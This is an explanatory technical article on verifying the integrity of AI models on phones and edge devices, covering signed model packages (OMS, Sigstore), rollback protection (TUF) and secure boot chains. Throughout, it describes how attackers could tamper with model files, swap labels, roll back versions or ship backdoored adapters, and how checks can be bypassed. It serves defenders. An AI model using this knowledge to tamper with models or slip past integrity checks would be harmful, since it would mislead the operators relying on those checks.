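# Integrity attestation for AI models on phones and edge devices

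## What can be altered in an on-device model and what each check can show

Integrity attestation for on-device AI means checking that the model on a phone, camera or other edge device is the one its developer released, and proving this to someone who cannot inspect the device. An edge device is a computer near the source of its data, such as a gateway in a building, rather than in a data centre. Most of the methods come from older work on software security: digital signatures, start-up checks, file digests and security chips that sign reports about the machine around them. Models need this protection because developers lose control of the file once they ship it to a device. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, a guidance page from a software security nonprofit, lists several ways in which on-device language models give attackers more openings, including compromised manufacturing, flaws in the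 operating system or firmware, and apps that an attacker has unpacked and rebuilt with a different model.

One example is a shop's gateway, a small computer on a stockroom shelf that runs a model on video from the shop's cameras to flag thefts, falls and blocked fire exits. The model file is 4 GiB. Nobody attends the gateway, which fetches new versions of the model over the network and sends its alerts to a monitoring service whose staff have never seen it. If someone altered the model to ignore one particular person, the change would probably go unnoticed for a long time, since every other alert would still arrive.

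### The parts of a deployed model

The core of a model is its weights, the learned numbers, and its computation graph, the list of operations that combines those numbers with an input to produce an output. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI in mobile apps, also includes descriptions of input and output formats, and resources such as labels, vocabularies and tokenizers. (A tokenizer cuts text into pieces and turns them into numbers.) Developers usually pack much of this into one file, in a format such as .tflite for Google's LiteRT or .mlmodel for Apple's Core ML. The model package is the weights together with all the other files needed to run them.

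The small files matter as much as the large weights file. If an attacker swaps two lines in the gateway's label file, "person on floor" and "empty aisle", the gateway will misreport both, even though the weights are unchanged. The code that crops, resizes and rescales each video frame is often in the app, outside the model package, and *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) counts tampering with it as an attack on integrity in its own right. Adapters are small add-on files of weights that change how a large model behaves, so an attacker can alter only the adapter and leave the 4 GiB base file alone.

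Huang and colleagues divide a mobile AI system into four layers. The input interface turns camera frames, text or other data into the numbers the model expects. The model artifact contains the weights and graph. The runtime loads the artifact, manages memory and sends operations to the processor or an accelerator, a chip built for this kind of arithmetic. The hardware isolation layer determines which of this work, if any, runs in a protected part of the chip. A check on the model file covers only the artifact layer, so it does not detect changes to the other three.

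### From download to accelerator

The gateway's model comes from a host, perhaps the vendor's update server or a public repository. An attacker with access to the host can replace the file or offer an old version under a new name. OWASP describes attackers who take over a supplier's account or create a lookalike. An encrypted connection does not prevent these attacks, because it protects the file only in transit.

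Any program with write access to the device's storage can change the stored model file, and so can a person who moves the storage card to a laptop. Editing the configuration line that names the file to load has the same effect and takes less work.

If a runtime checks a model file while loading it, the check misses any change made between the check and the model's use. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes this time-of-check gap for models that the main processor verifies and a graphics processor then runs. Reading a 4 GiB file from ordinary flash storage takes seconds or longer, which gives an attacker on the device time to act. Some runtimes also convert the weights into a layout that suits the accelerator and store the converted copy, which the developer never signed, on disk. Huang and colleagues therefore want protection to cover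 every form the model takes on the device, including the transformed ones.

Any software with sufficient privileges can access the weights in memory. Peripherals with direct memory access, meaning hardware that reads and writes memory without going through the main processor, may also be able to reach them; the GPU paper lists malicious devices of this kind as a threat to graphics memory. After the accelerator produces a result, other code turns it into an alert. An attacker who controls this code can forge the alert without altering the model.

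### Hashes, signatures and what they rest on

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits whether the input is a label file of a few lines or the gateway's 4 GiB, which is about 34 billion bits. Flip one of those bits and the digest comes out completely different. The definitions in NIST's *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, rest on what nobody can feasibly compute. Write H for the function and m for a file:

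- Preimage resistance: given a digest h, nobody can find a file m with H(m) = h.
- Second preimage resistance: given m, nobody can find a different file m′ with H(m′) = H(m).
- Collision resistance: nobody can find any two different files m and m′ with H(m) = H(m′).

Second preimage resistance protects a model that has already been released. An attacker who wants to replace it must find another file with the same digest, which takes on the order of 2^256 attempts for a sound 256-bit hash. Collision resistance matters when the attacker helps to make the file. A contractor could in principle prepare a harmless model and a harmful one with the same digest, submit the harmless one for approval and ship the harmful one. Finding such a pair by trial and error takes about 2^128 attempts, which is far fewer than 2^256 but still infeasible.

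Anyone can compute a hash, however, so an attacker can replace both the model and its reference hash (the digest of the approved file) if they are stored together. A digital signature solves this problem by tying the digest to a key. The developer signs with a private key, and the device verifies the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. NIST's *digital signature* lists three services: showing who signed, showing that the data has not changed since, and preventing the signer from credibly denying it later.

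The device still needs a way to verify whose public key it holds. A certificate is a signed statement that binds a key to a name, and NIST's *Certificate Chain* describes an ordered list of certificates that starts with the signer's own, passes through one or more authorities, and ends with a root certificate. The gateway can hold a single root certificate from its manufacturer and accept any model-signing key that a valid chain links to that root. The developer can then change signing keys without visiting the shops. But anyone who steals an authority's private key can issue certificates that the gateway will accept.

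No further signature verifies the root certificate or the code that reads it. Checking has to start from a root of trust, which NIST's *roots of trust* defines most briefly as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". In most devices, this is a small amount of start-up code in read-only memory, plus a key or the digest of a key that the manufacturer fixes in the chip. Trust then extends from one software module to the next. In the boot sequence that NIST's *chain of trust* describes, each module must measure the next one, by computing its digest, before handing over control.

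*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, describes a device with three such stages: code in read-only memory, a bootloader and an operating system kernel. It notes that the kernel could then measure an application. On the gateway, that extra stage matters most, because an unbroken chain up to the kernel shows nothing about a model file that a program opens later.

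The remaining tool is a trusted execution environment, or TEE. *Trusted execution environments*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, defines a TEE as a secure area inside the processor that runs code in isolation from the rest of the system. Arm's TrustZone is a common example. A TEE is meant to keep keys and checking code out of an attacker's reach even after the main operating system is compromised. It has little memory, so a 4 GiB model will often run partly or wholly outside it. To work around this, *AttestLLM* (2025) proposes a scheme for on-device language models in which the TEE periodically checks randomly chosen layers of the model and resets the device if a check fails. Because the choice is random, an attacker can't know which layers to leave unaltered.

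### Four measures and four attackers

With a signed model package, the device installs the package only if the developer's signature verifies. With secure boot, each start-up stage verifies the next stage's signature and runs that stage only if the signature is valid. With a load-time hash check, the program that loads the model recomputes the file's digest, or checks the file block by block against a hash tree, and compares the result with a value recorded beforehand. With remote attestation, the device sends a signed report of its state to a remote verifier, which compares the report with expected values. The signing key is usually stored in a phone's security hardware or in a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a dedicated chip or firmware component.

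How much these checks help depends on what the attacker can access. Some attackers alter the file in transit or where it is hosted, without ever touching the device. They include people who repackage an app by unpacking it, swapping the model and signing the result with a different key, and then persuade victims to download it from a link.

A malicious app runs on the device with ordinary permissions. It can reach another app's model only if that app stored the file where other apps can reach it, or if a system flaw lets the malicious app gain higher privileges. If it gains control of the kernel, it belongs with the next group.

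An owner or intruder with full control of the operating system can rewrite files, patch the loader to skip its check, and write directly into memory. A device is compromised when an attacker controls its kernel or a layer below it. Owners can gain this control more easily than intruders can. Huang and colleagues judge attacks on the model file to be among the more practical ones because attackers can work at leisure on their own installation. Interfering with another person's running device is harder.

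The last attacker has physical access to the chips and can rewrite storage with external equipment, tap the wires between components, or disturb the power supply to make the processor skip an instruction. For the shop gateway, this attacker could be anyone with the right tools who is left alone in the stockroom.

Huang and colleagues sort attackers differently, by whether they manipulate the input, the model or its execution. They consider controlling the input less practical because a phone's user normally decides what the camera sees. That reasoning does not apply in a shop, where every visitor supplies part of the input. None of the four measures helps against a visitor wearing a shirt with a misleading pattern, because the model and the device are still exactly as approved.

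Against the four attackers, the designers of these measures claim roughly the following:

| Measure | Alters the file in transit or at the host | Malicious app on the device | Full control of the operating system | Physical access to the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model package | Device rejects the altered package | Device rejects a forged package; no claim for changes after installation | No claim: the attacker can remove the check | No claim for changes after installation |
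| Secure boot | No claim about the model | Device refuses start-up code that the app has altered | Device refuses an altered kernel at the next start; no claim for a kernel taken over while running | Device refuses start-up code rewritten in storage; no claim if the root of trust itself gives way |
| Load-time hash check | Loader rejects the file, if the reference hash arrived by a trustworthy route | Loader rejects a file changed before the check | No claim: the attacker can remove the check | Loader rejects a file rewritten in storage, if the loader and reference hash are intact |
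| Remote attestation | Verifier sees a wrong model, if the report covers the model | Verifier sees altered software that the report covers | Verifier sees altered start-up software; the attacker cannot extract the signing key | Hardware resists extraction of the signing key, to a degree that varies by product |

Several of these table entries are true only if another measure works. A hash check is ordinary code, and Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker can reverse engineer, repackage or modify at runtime the code that checks inside a mobile app depend on. Secure boot protects the lower layers that this code relies on. Attestation lets an outsider detect changes to those layers, and to the model if the report includes it.

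### Two parties who want assurance

The shopkeeper is worried about a tampered model, so a gateway that refuses to load one gives them most of what they need, though in an unattended stockroom somebody still has to notice that the cameras have stopped sending alerts. The monitoring service receives those alerts over the network and has to decide whether to believe them, so its concern is a tampered device.

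Birkholz and colleagues designed their architecture for a service that must decide whether to trust a device. They call the device the "attester" and the service the "relying party". A verifier appraises the device's evidence to help the service decide. They treat trust as a choice one party makes about another, and trustworthiness as a quality of the other party that can inform that choice. A report can provide evidence of trustworthiness, but someone must still set the policy for making a decision from that evidence.

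The two interests can also conflict. In one use case, a manufacturer releases a model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that passes attestation, and the customer who bought the device is among the possible attackers. To the service, a shopkeeper who installs their own operating system on the gateway looks much like an intruder. Attestation also does little for a shopkeeper who checks only the gateway's own status page, because whoever controls the gateway also controls that page. The shopkeeper would have to get the verifier's answer through another device.

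*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes a scheme for microcontrollers that also separates the model's provider from the consumer who wants an answer. A verifier checks a proof that a particular output came from the expected function. This is a stronger guarantee than a report on the device's software because it covers the individual result, but the scheme still assumes secure boot.

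### Integrity, secrecy and good behaviour

Signatures protect authenticity and integrity but not confidentiality, as IEEE's *Digital signatures* notes. An intruder with privileged access can copy the whole model out of storage without altering it, and every integrity check will still pass. Research has focused mainly on secrecy. Of the 44 defence papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, 27 protect intellectual property, chiefly against theft of the model, and only three address integrity. Results on protecting intellectual property do not automatically apply to integrity. For example, a shop that runs a freely published model does not need to keep it secret but still needs to know that nobody has changed it.

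A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved certain bytes, but the model may still do harm. OWASP calls models "binary black boxes" and says that inspecting the file offers little assurance. In one of its scenarios, an attacker infiltrates a supplier and alters an adapter meant for an on-device language model. If the supplier then signs that adapter, the gateway will install it, load it and attest to it correctly, even if it contains hidden behaviour. A developer can produce a similar result without an attacker by training a model badly.

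A valid signature also does not show that a package is current. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) tested signed packs of reference text on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer that could serve as a cheap gateway. Signature and hash checks rejected a pack from an unknown signer, one with a modified passage and one whose search index came from a different build. Sequence numbers can also prevent rollback, in which someone replaces a pack with an older one that is still validly signed, as long as the device keeps its record of the last version. They cannot be used to detect that someone is withholding newer packs. Anyone who can block the shop gateway's connection to its update server can therefore keep a model with a known flaw in service while every check on the device passes.

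## Signed model packages

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signing all the files in a model package together. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed it with companies including Google and NVIDIA. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced the first stable version of the signing software on 4 April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) presented the format as a separate standard on 25 June, so that other programmers could write compatible tools.

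### From files to signature and back

A developer signs the shop gateway's package in four steps:

1. The signing tool hashes every file in the package directory.
2. It lists each file's path and digest in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature in a separate file, called model.sig by default, and leaves the model files as they were.

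A simplified manifest for the gateway might look like this, with invented digests cut to their first eight characters:

```
config.json         3f9a61c2...
labels.txt          b07e44d9...
preprocess.json     5d22f71b...
weights.bin         91c5e8a0...
```

The gateway first checks the signature on the manifest against a key it already trusts. It then hashes its own copies of the files to build a second manifest and compares the two. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, counts the signature as valid only if every entry matches. The gateway must also treat a missing model.sig as a failure, because otherwise an attacker could bypass the check by deleting the file.

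If one byte of weights.bin changes, its digest no longer matches. The same happens to labels.txt if someone swaps "person on floor" and "empty aisle". Renaming labels.txt doesn't change its digest, but verification still fails because the signed path is missing and an unknown path has appeared. Adding a file, such as an adapter that the loading program might pick up, also makes the manifests differ. Sigstore's *Releases*, the signing software's change log, lists an option added in version 1.1.0 to ignore unsigned files. Turning it on removes the protection against added files.

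Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if each file were signed separately, users could mix signed files from different releases. An attacker could pair the gateway's current weights with last year's label file, and both signatures would verify. A single signed manifest prevents this by specifying which file versions belong together. In Red Hat's demonstration on IBM's Granite 3.2 model, verification succeeded on the signed copy and failed after the tester deleted config.json.

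For large models, the tool can split a file into blocks and hash them in parallel. With 1 GB blocks, the gateway's 4 GiB weights file would have five digests in the manifest. The developer signs only the short manifest, so after changing the configuration file, they must rehash that file and sign a new manifest, but they don't have to rehash the weights.

The model.sig file has three nested layers. The innermost is the manifest, written as an in-toto statement, a standard form for claims about software. An envelope around the manifest holds the signature, and a Sigstore bundle around the envelope adds the material needed for verification, such as a certificate chain. Because the signature is outside the model, developers can use the same method for any model format.

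Errors in the checking program can defeat these protections. According to Sigstore's change log, version 1.0 of the command-line tool could report success after verification had failed. An update script that relied on the tool's exit code could therefore have installed a tampered model on the gateway. Version 1.0.1 fixed the fault.

The manifest also protects only the files the developer includes. Sigstore's programming guide, *model_signing*, shows how to exclude a README file from the hashing, and the same setting can exclude any other path. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other auxiliary files that developers often modify after signing the weights. Signing the whole release and verifying it at the time of use prevents that attack, but the paper reports that developers of openly shared models rarely do this.

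### Keys for a device that is often offline

In the simplest arrangement, the manufacturer installs the developer's bare public key on each gateway, which can then verify packages without a network connection or a correct clock. The gateway must use this installed key even if model.sig also contains one, because an attacker could replace the files, the signature and the enclosed key together. Changing the installed key later is harder, because every gateway must receive the new key by a route that an attacker can't use.

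Company certificates avoid that problem and work offline, since the signature file supplies the rest of the chain up to the root certificate on the gateway. But the gateway needs a roughly correct clock to tell whether a certificate has expired, and occasional contact with the vendor to check for revoked certificates.

Verification also depends on how the device gets the certificate. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download it from NGC, the company catalogue that also supplies the models. An attacker who controlled NGC could give a new user a false certificate along with a false model. A gateway with the real certificate installed at the factory would reject that model.

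Sigstore replaces the long-lived signing key with an account. The developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated training job presents its own identity. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties the signing key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signing in a public, append-only log, and the signature file includes proof of the log entry so that users can verify the model after the certificate expires. Google recommends this method as the default because most developers don't want to manage keys or replace them after a theft.

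A gateway can also do this check offline, since Sigstore supports offline verification in general (Sigstore, *Cosign v3 is now available*, 2025). It needs Sigstore's public keys and the exact identity it should accept. If no identity is specified, anyone with an account at the identity provider could sign a package that the gateway would install. IBM's instructions for its Granite models therefore name both an IBM email address and IBM's own identity provider. Sigstore's keys also change over time, so a gateway that was offline during a change may reject a genuine new package until it fetches the new keys.

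Split-view attacks, in which different users receive different models under the same name, are still possible with a public log, although Google says the log rules them out. The proof shows the gateway that its model is in the log, but someone who controls the signing account could log two models and send one of them only to the gateway. The real developer could notice the second model by checking the log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to watch for entries under their own identity, and describes a monitoring tool as still in development.

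### Three routes to a phone

Phones already check app signatures, so a model may have some protection even if its developer adds none. The level of protection depends on how the model reaches the phone.

If the model is inside the app, the app's signature covers it. Android's current signature schemes protect the whole app package, and a phone will not install the package if someone has altered the model file inside. Apple's code signatures include digests of an app's resource files, so they cover a bundled model too. Both checks happen at installation. While an app runs, iOS checks pages of executable code as it loads them, but it treats a model as data and does not check it this way. If an app copies its model into ordinary storage before loading it, the signature does not cover that copy.

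An app signature shows different things on iOS and Android. Apple requires apps to be signed with a certificate it issued. Android accepts a certificate made by the developer and uses it mainly to confirm that an update comes from the same source as the installed version. An Android phone can therefore install a repackaged app as a new app, but not as an update to the original. When developers publish Android app bundles through Google Play, Google builds the final packages and signs them with a key it holds. The signature on the phone then depends on Google's build process as well as on what the developer uploaded.

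If the app downloads its model later, the app's signature can't directly cover the new file, because the developer signed the app before the download. The developer can extend the protection by putting either the model's reference hash or a public key in the app. A hash allows exactly one model, so every new model requires an app update. A public key allows any model signed with the matching private key, but brings back the problems of replacing keys and refusing old releases. Either way, the app itself has to check the model. If the app uses Apple's Core ML to compile a downloaded model on the phone, it should check the file before compilation, because the compiled copy has different bytes and won't match the developer's hash.

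Some models come with the operating system. Android apps can use Google's Gemini Nano through a system service called AICore, and iOS apps can use Apple's built-in language model through its Foundation Models framework. The app sends and receives text without handling the weights, so the app's signature doesn't protect them and its developer has no model file to check. The operating system's vendor can also replace the model without changing the app or its signature.

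### Old releases, old keys and stolen keys

Suppose the gateway's vendor discovers that version 7 of the model misses people who fall near the freezers, and releases version 8. The signature on version 7 is still valid. The manifest can include a version number, but OMS verification compares files with digests and doesn't check which release is newest. An attacker who can deliver files to the gateway can therefore send it version 7 again, and the old model will pass verification.

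The usual remedy is a version counter, like the sequence numbers in the Raspberry Pi test of signed packs. The developer must sign the number together with the manifest, or an attacker could relabel version 7 as version 9. The counter also needs protected storage, because an intruder with full control of the operating system can reset a number in an ordinary file. A TPM can hold a counter that only goes up. If the vendor wants to return to the old weights, it has to reissue them under a higher number. Similarly, Android normally refuses to install an older version of an app over a newer one, which also protects the models inside the app.

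To notice that someone is withholding version 8, the gateway needs information that goes out of date. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for software updates, combines version numbers with expiry dates in four kinds of small signed file:

- The targets file lists the available packages and their digests.
- The snapshot file records the current version of the targets file.
- The timestamp file identifies the current snapshot. It expires quickly, and the vendor signs a new one often.
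- The root file names the keys allowed to sign each kind of file, and how many of them must sign.

A device that follows TUF rejects any of these files that has expired or has a lower version number than one it has already accepted. If the vendor's timestamp files expire after seven days, an attacker who cuts the gateway's connection can hide version 8 for at most a week before the gateway can tell that its information is out of date. This limit holds only if the gateway's clock is right, and an attacker who can set the clock back can postpone the expiry.

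The vendor also has to decide what the gateway does when the information expires. If it stops running the model, a broken router or anyone who unplugs the network cable could turn off fall detection in the shop. For this gateway, it's probably better to keep running the installed model, refuse new packages that rely on expired files, and warn the shopkeeper. A device that opens a door might need to stop running its model instead.

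Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its own verification keys. securesign's *Model Transparency*, the guide to a variant of the signing software, describes how TUF handles changes to those keys after an initial setup. A gateway can't use these key updates to determine which release of a model is current, so a vendor that wants protection against rollback must also publish TUF files for its models.

The gateway may receive a package whose certificate was valid on the day of signing but has since expired. An ordinary certificate chain contains no reliable evidence of when the developer signed, so the gateway can't distinguish this package from one that a thief signed with a stolen key after the certificate expired. Sigstore's log entry provides the signing time, and vendors using company certificates can get similar evidence from a timestamping service.

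Revocation takes effect only when the device learns of it. If the vendor discovers a key theft on Monday but the gateway doesn't reconnect until Friday, the gateway will accept the thief's packages until then. A stolen bare key is worse because it has no expiry date and the thief's signatures appear in no public log. TUF can limit the damage by requiring signatures from several keys, for instance two out of three that different people store offline. Developers can also sign with a key inside a hardware token, which the OMS software has supported since version 1.1.0. The token makes the key hard to copy, though an attacker who controls the computer it is plugged into may still be able to sign with the key.

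Short-lived certificates make a stolen signing key of little use, but they don't invalidate a bad signature. If someone takes over the developer's Sigstore identity for an hour and signs a harmful model, that signature will still verify next year, just as a genuine one will. To block the model, the developer has to make devices reject its digest or install only packages listed in current TUF files.

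### Changes made before signing

Google argues for model signing on the assumption that the training infrastructure is "trustworthy and not compromised". OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), an interview with Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI work, mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by altering a saved checkpoint. A signature made at the end of such a run would protect the sabotaged model from later changes but would not reveal the sabotage.

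CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. NVIDIA signs just before publishing, after it has trained, optimised and packaged the model. Its signature protects users only against later changes, so they have to rely on NVIDIA's internal controls for the earlier steps.

The SolarWinds attackers put malicious code into the company's build system, and the company then signed the result through its normal process, so the attack did not depend on a leaked signing key. CoSAI cites it as an example of what can happen when a key leaks and presents short-lived certificates as the emerging alternative, but such certificates would not have prevented this attack.

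Provenance records address this problem more directly. In CoSAI's scheme, an integrity claim ties a model to a digest. A provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim might give its score on a test. A named party signs each claim, and the user decides which parties to believe. *Position*, a paper from the 2025 ICML machine learning conference, argues that Sigstore could support signed models and proofs about the datasets behind them. Such records would help a vendor find every model trained on a dataset that later turned out to be poisoned. A signed claim can still be false, and CoSAI's remedy is to trust its author less afterwards.

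Developers disagree about where these records should go. Maruseac told OpenSSF in July 2026 that version 2 of the format would put all claims about a model into a single file, since a long chain of changes could otherwise leave users with dozens of files. He acknowledged that in an early design, which gave each claim its own line, somebody could delete a line. In the issue-tracker proposal *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues for keeping the model signature independent of other claims, because adding a security scan later could otherwise invalidate the original signature. A user who needs a particular claim could refuse any model that lacks it. That would work for the gateway if its vendor writes the rule before an attacker removes the claim.

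Provenance has a large gap at quantization, which means rounding a model's weights to fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller device. The original developer may sign the full-precision weights, but people often run a quantized file that someone else made from them. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked how often an outsider could recreate such a file exactly. They examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that use GGUF, a common format for running models on ordinary computers. Of the 198 with usable files, none recorded everything needed to recreate them exactly.

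That zero partly reflects how strict the test was. Liu and Tsai required a record of the build environment, such as the compiler and its arithmetic settings, and GGUF has no field for one. They also tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed the other inputs. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files they tested. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the network, seven of eight target files matched bit for bit on x86 processors and five of eight on Arm. So publishers could make many more files reproducible by disclosing more.

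Without an exact match, a checker has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Liu and Tsai found that changes spread evenly over up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass for ordinary variation between builds, and that a targeted edit to one part of the model evaded their statistical test. A signature on the quantized file doesn't solve this, because it shows who released the file, not whether it was faithfully produced from the original weights. The gateway's vendor can vouch for both steps if it quantizes its own model and signs the result. But if it signs a quantized file downloaded from a stranger, its customers receive a valid signature even if the stranger tampered with the model.

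### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA says that it has signed every model it publishes in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, but Maruseac dates the change to April and Sigstore dates it to July. NVIDIA's date is plausible even though it falls before the stable release of the signing software, because version 1.0.1 added support for older experimental signatures already in production use.

IBM publishes signatures for its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. Kaggle, a model and dataset hub owned by Google, now signs models on upload and verifies them on its own servers, according to Maruseac. Version 1.1.1 of the signing software, released on 10 October 2025, was still labelled "Alpha" in its package listing, although the software has been described as "stable". In July 2026 Maruseac expected version 1.2 "soon".

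Verification lags behind signing. NVIDIA shows a badge on signed models and gives users the commands to verify them, but leaves users to run the check. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that even in data centres, operators have to set up verification by hand when their servers download NVIDIA's signed models. Red Hat distributes a tool that can add the check automatically, but it is built for Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers, rather than for phones.

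No on-device runtime is known to verify OMS signatures by default. In the July 2026 interview, Maruseac described checks built into PyTorch and JAX, two common machine learning frameworks, as a future possibility. He also named Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models on personal computers, as a place where volunteers could still add model signing. The main OMS library is in Python, which suits a gateway running Linux better than a phone app, and there is also a Go version. For now, the gateway's vendor has to write the code that runs the verifier and rejects the package if the check fails. Most developers whose apps download models would have to do the same.

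## Secure boot and hash checks at model load

Checking a model package is of little use if an attacker can edit the program that does the checking. Secure boot can protect that program, but on most devices its chain of checks ends before the model, so the program that loads the model has to check it.

### From the chip to the system partition

An Android phone divides its storage into partitions. The boot partition holds the kernel, the system and vendor partitions hold Android and the manufacturer's additions to it, and the data partition holds the user's apps and files. Android Verified Boot (AVB) is the secure-boot design that Google publishes with Android's source code. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Implement dm-verity*, most manufacturers start the chain from a key burned into the device, which nobody can change after it leaves the factory. A locked phone then starts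 in five steps:

1. Code in the chip's read-only memory verifies the first bootloader with the burned-in key.
2. Each bootloader verifies the next one.
3. The last bootloader reads a small block of signed data called VBMeta and verifies its signature.
4. It loads the whole boot partition into memory, hashes it, and starts the kernel only if the digest matches the one in VBMeta.
5. The kernel receives the root digests of two hash trees, one for the system partition and one for the vendor partition, and uses them to check each block as it reads it.

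The boot partition is small and the phone reads it only once per start, so hashing all of it takes little time and power. The system partition is so large that hashing it at every start would delay the phone and drain its battery.

VBMeta can also delegate a partition to someone else. As the Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* explains, VBMeta then contains the partition's name and a second public key. Whoever holds the matching private key can release new versions of that partition without changing the main VBMeta. The manufacturer can withdraw this permission by releasing a new VBMeta.

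An old release of Android still has a valid signature, and the Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes how an attacker could exploit that. The attacker, who has taken over the kernel but would lose control at the next restart, installs an older release with a known flaw, restarts the phone into it, and uses the flaw to install something that survives later restarts. To prevent this, VBMeta includes a rollback index, a number that the manufacturer raises when it fixes security flaws. The phone keeps the highest number it has accepted in tamper-evident storage, where the bootloader can detect changes made from inside Android, and refuses any release with a lower number.

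The phone raises the stored number only after a new release has started successfully. Many phones keep two copies of the operating system, in slots A and B, so that they can return to the old copy if an update fails. Suppose slot A has index 42 and a new release in slot B has index 43. If the phone stored 43 before trying slot B and the new release then failed to start, it could no longer go back to slot A. Once slot B has started successfully, the phone stores 43 and will no longer start the old release in slot A.

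Rollback protection depends on how the manufacturer numbers its releases. If two releases have the same index, either can replace the other. The index is 0 unless the manufacturer sets it, and a manufacturer who never raises it has no rollback protection.

The rules above apply to a locked phone. If the phone is unlocked, the bootloader shows a warning and then starts the operating system even if it lacks a valid signature, as the Android Open Source Project's *Device state* explains. Developers need this state to test their own software. Switching between the two states requires physical confirmation and wipes the data partition. On Google's Pixel phones, an owner can also unlock the phone, install their own key and lock it again. The phone then accepts software signed with either the owner's key or the manufacturer's.

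The bootloader reports these cases to Android as green for a locked phone with the manufacturer's key, yellow for a locked phone with the owner's key, and orange for an unlocked phone. For yellow and orange, the Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow* also recommends a ten-second warning screen at every start. The shop gateway has no screen. AVB's designers suggest lights or similar signals for such devices, but nobody may be in the stockroom to see them. Physical confirmation is also a weak barrier there, since anyone left alone with the gateway can press a button. The wipe at least deletes a downloaded model, so the monitoring service should detect an interruption.

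The phone detects an altered block of the system partition only when it reads that block, and it then restarts immediately. A phone that needed the block at every start would restart forever, so the bootloader switches to a second mode in which the kernel returns a read error to the program requesting the data. The phone also displays a warning that it is corrupt, and it stays in this mode until someone installs a new release.

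### Apple devices, PCs and Jetson boards

An iPhone's boot chain works in a similar way, but Apple is the only signer. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes read-only code that contains the public key of Apple's root certificate authority and verifies the iBoot bootloader, which then verifies the kernel. Ordinary iPhones have no equivalent of Android's unlocked state or owner-supplied key. If iBoot fails verification, the phone enters a recovery mode, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore its factory settings.

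Apple also signs its digests together, much as Android does with VBMeta. *An analysis of iBoot's Image4 parser*, by the independent researcher amarioguy (2025), found that Apple signs one manifest containing the digests of all the boot components and, since iOS 15, the root digest of the system volume. Apple calls this root digest a seal because it depends on every byte of the volume. On Macs with Apple chips, the bootloader verifies the seal before the kernel starts.

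PCs and many gateways start through UEFI, a standard for the firmware that launches an operating system. With UEFI Secure Boot, the firmware keeps one list of accepted keys and digests and another of revoked ones, and runs a bootloader only if the lists allow it. Many machines ship with Microsoft's keys installed, so Linux distributors usually ask Microsoft to sign a small first loader, which contains the distributor's own key and verifies the later stages up to the kernel.

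A PC with UEFI Secure Boot accepts bootloaders from many suppliers, and its owner can usually replace the keys or turn the check off in the firmware settings. Secure Boot also doesn't verify the firmware that performs it, so the manufacturer needs a separate processor feature to do that. Many PCs combine secure boot with measured boot, which records digests for a remote verifier without blocking anything.

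Jetson boards are NVIDIA's small computers for running AI at the edge. Their read-only code verifies the bootloader with keys stored in fuses, which are bits that a vendor can change from 0 to 1 but, as NVIDIA notes, never back. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, the fuse-based checks end at the bootloader. NVIDIA documents UEFI Secure Boot and kernel module signing as separate features for the later stages. A gateway vendor that set the fuses but enabled neither feature would leave the kernel open to replacement.

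Some boards run AVB on U-Boot, an open-source bootloader. U-Boot's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* treats the bootloader's integrity as out of scope, so these boards also need the chip's own secure boot. They need OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the TEE, to enforce the lock state and the rollback index. The document calls verification without OP-TEE "advisory". Two gateways sold with Android Verified Boot can therefore differ greatly in what they block.

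### Where the chain stops

Hash trees of this kind suit only partitions that stay the same between updates. Saving a file changes some blocks, so the root digest no longer matches and the phone treats the change as tampering. The data partition has to accept writes, so AVB leaves it out. Apps from a store and the models they download are on the data partition. An older edition of Android's compatibility rules, the Android Open Source Project's *9.10. Device Integrity*, strongly recommended that manufacturers use the boot chain to verify apps with special privileges, but did not require it.

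The gateway's 4 GiB model is also on a writable partition, because the gateway downloads new versions. An attacker who edits the model there changes none of the digests that secure boot checks, so the gateway starts normally and reports no fault. On a typical Linux gateway, the secure boot chain often ends at the kernel, which leaves the program that loads the model as exposed as the model itself.

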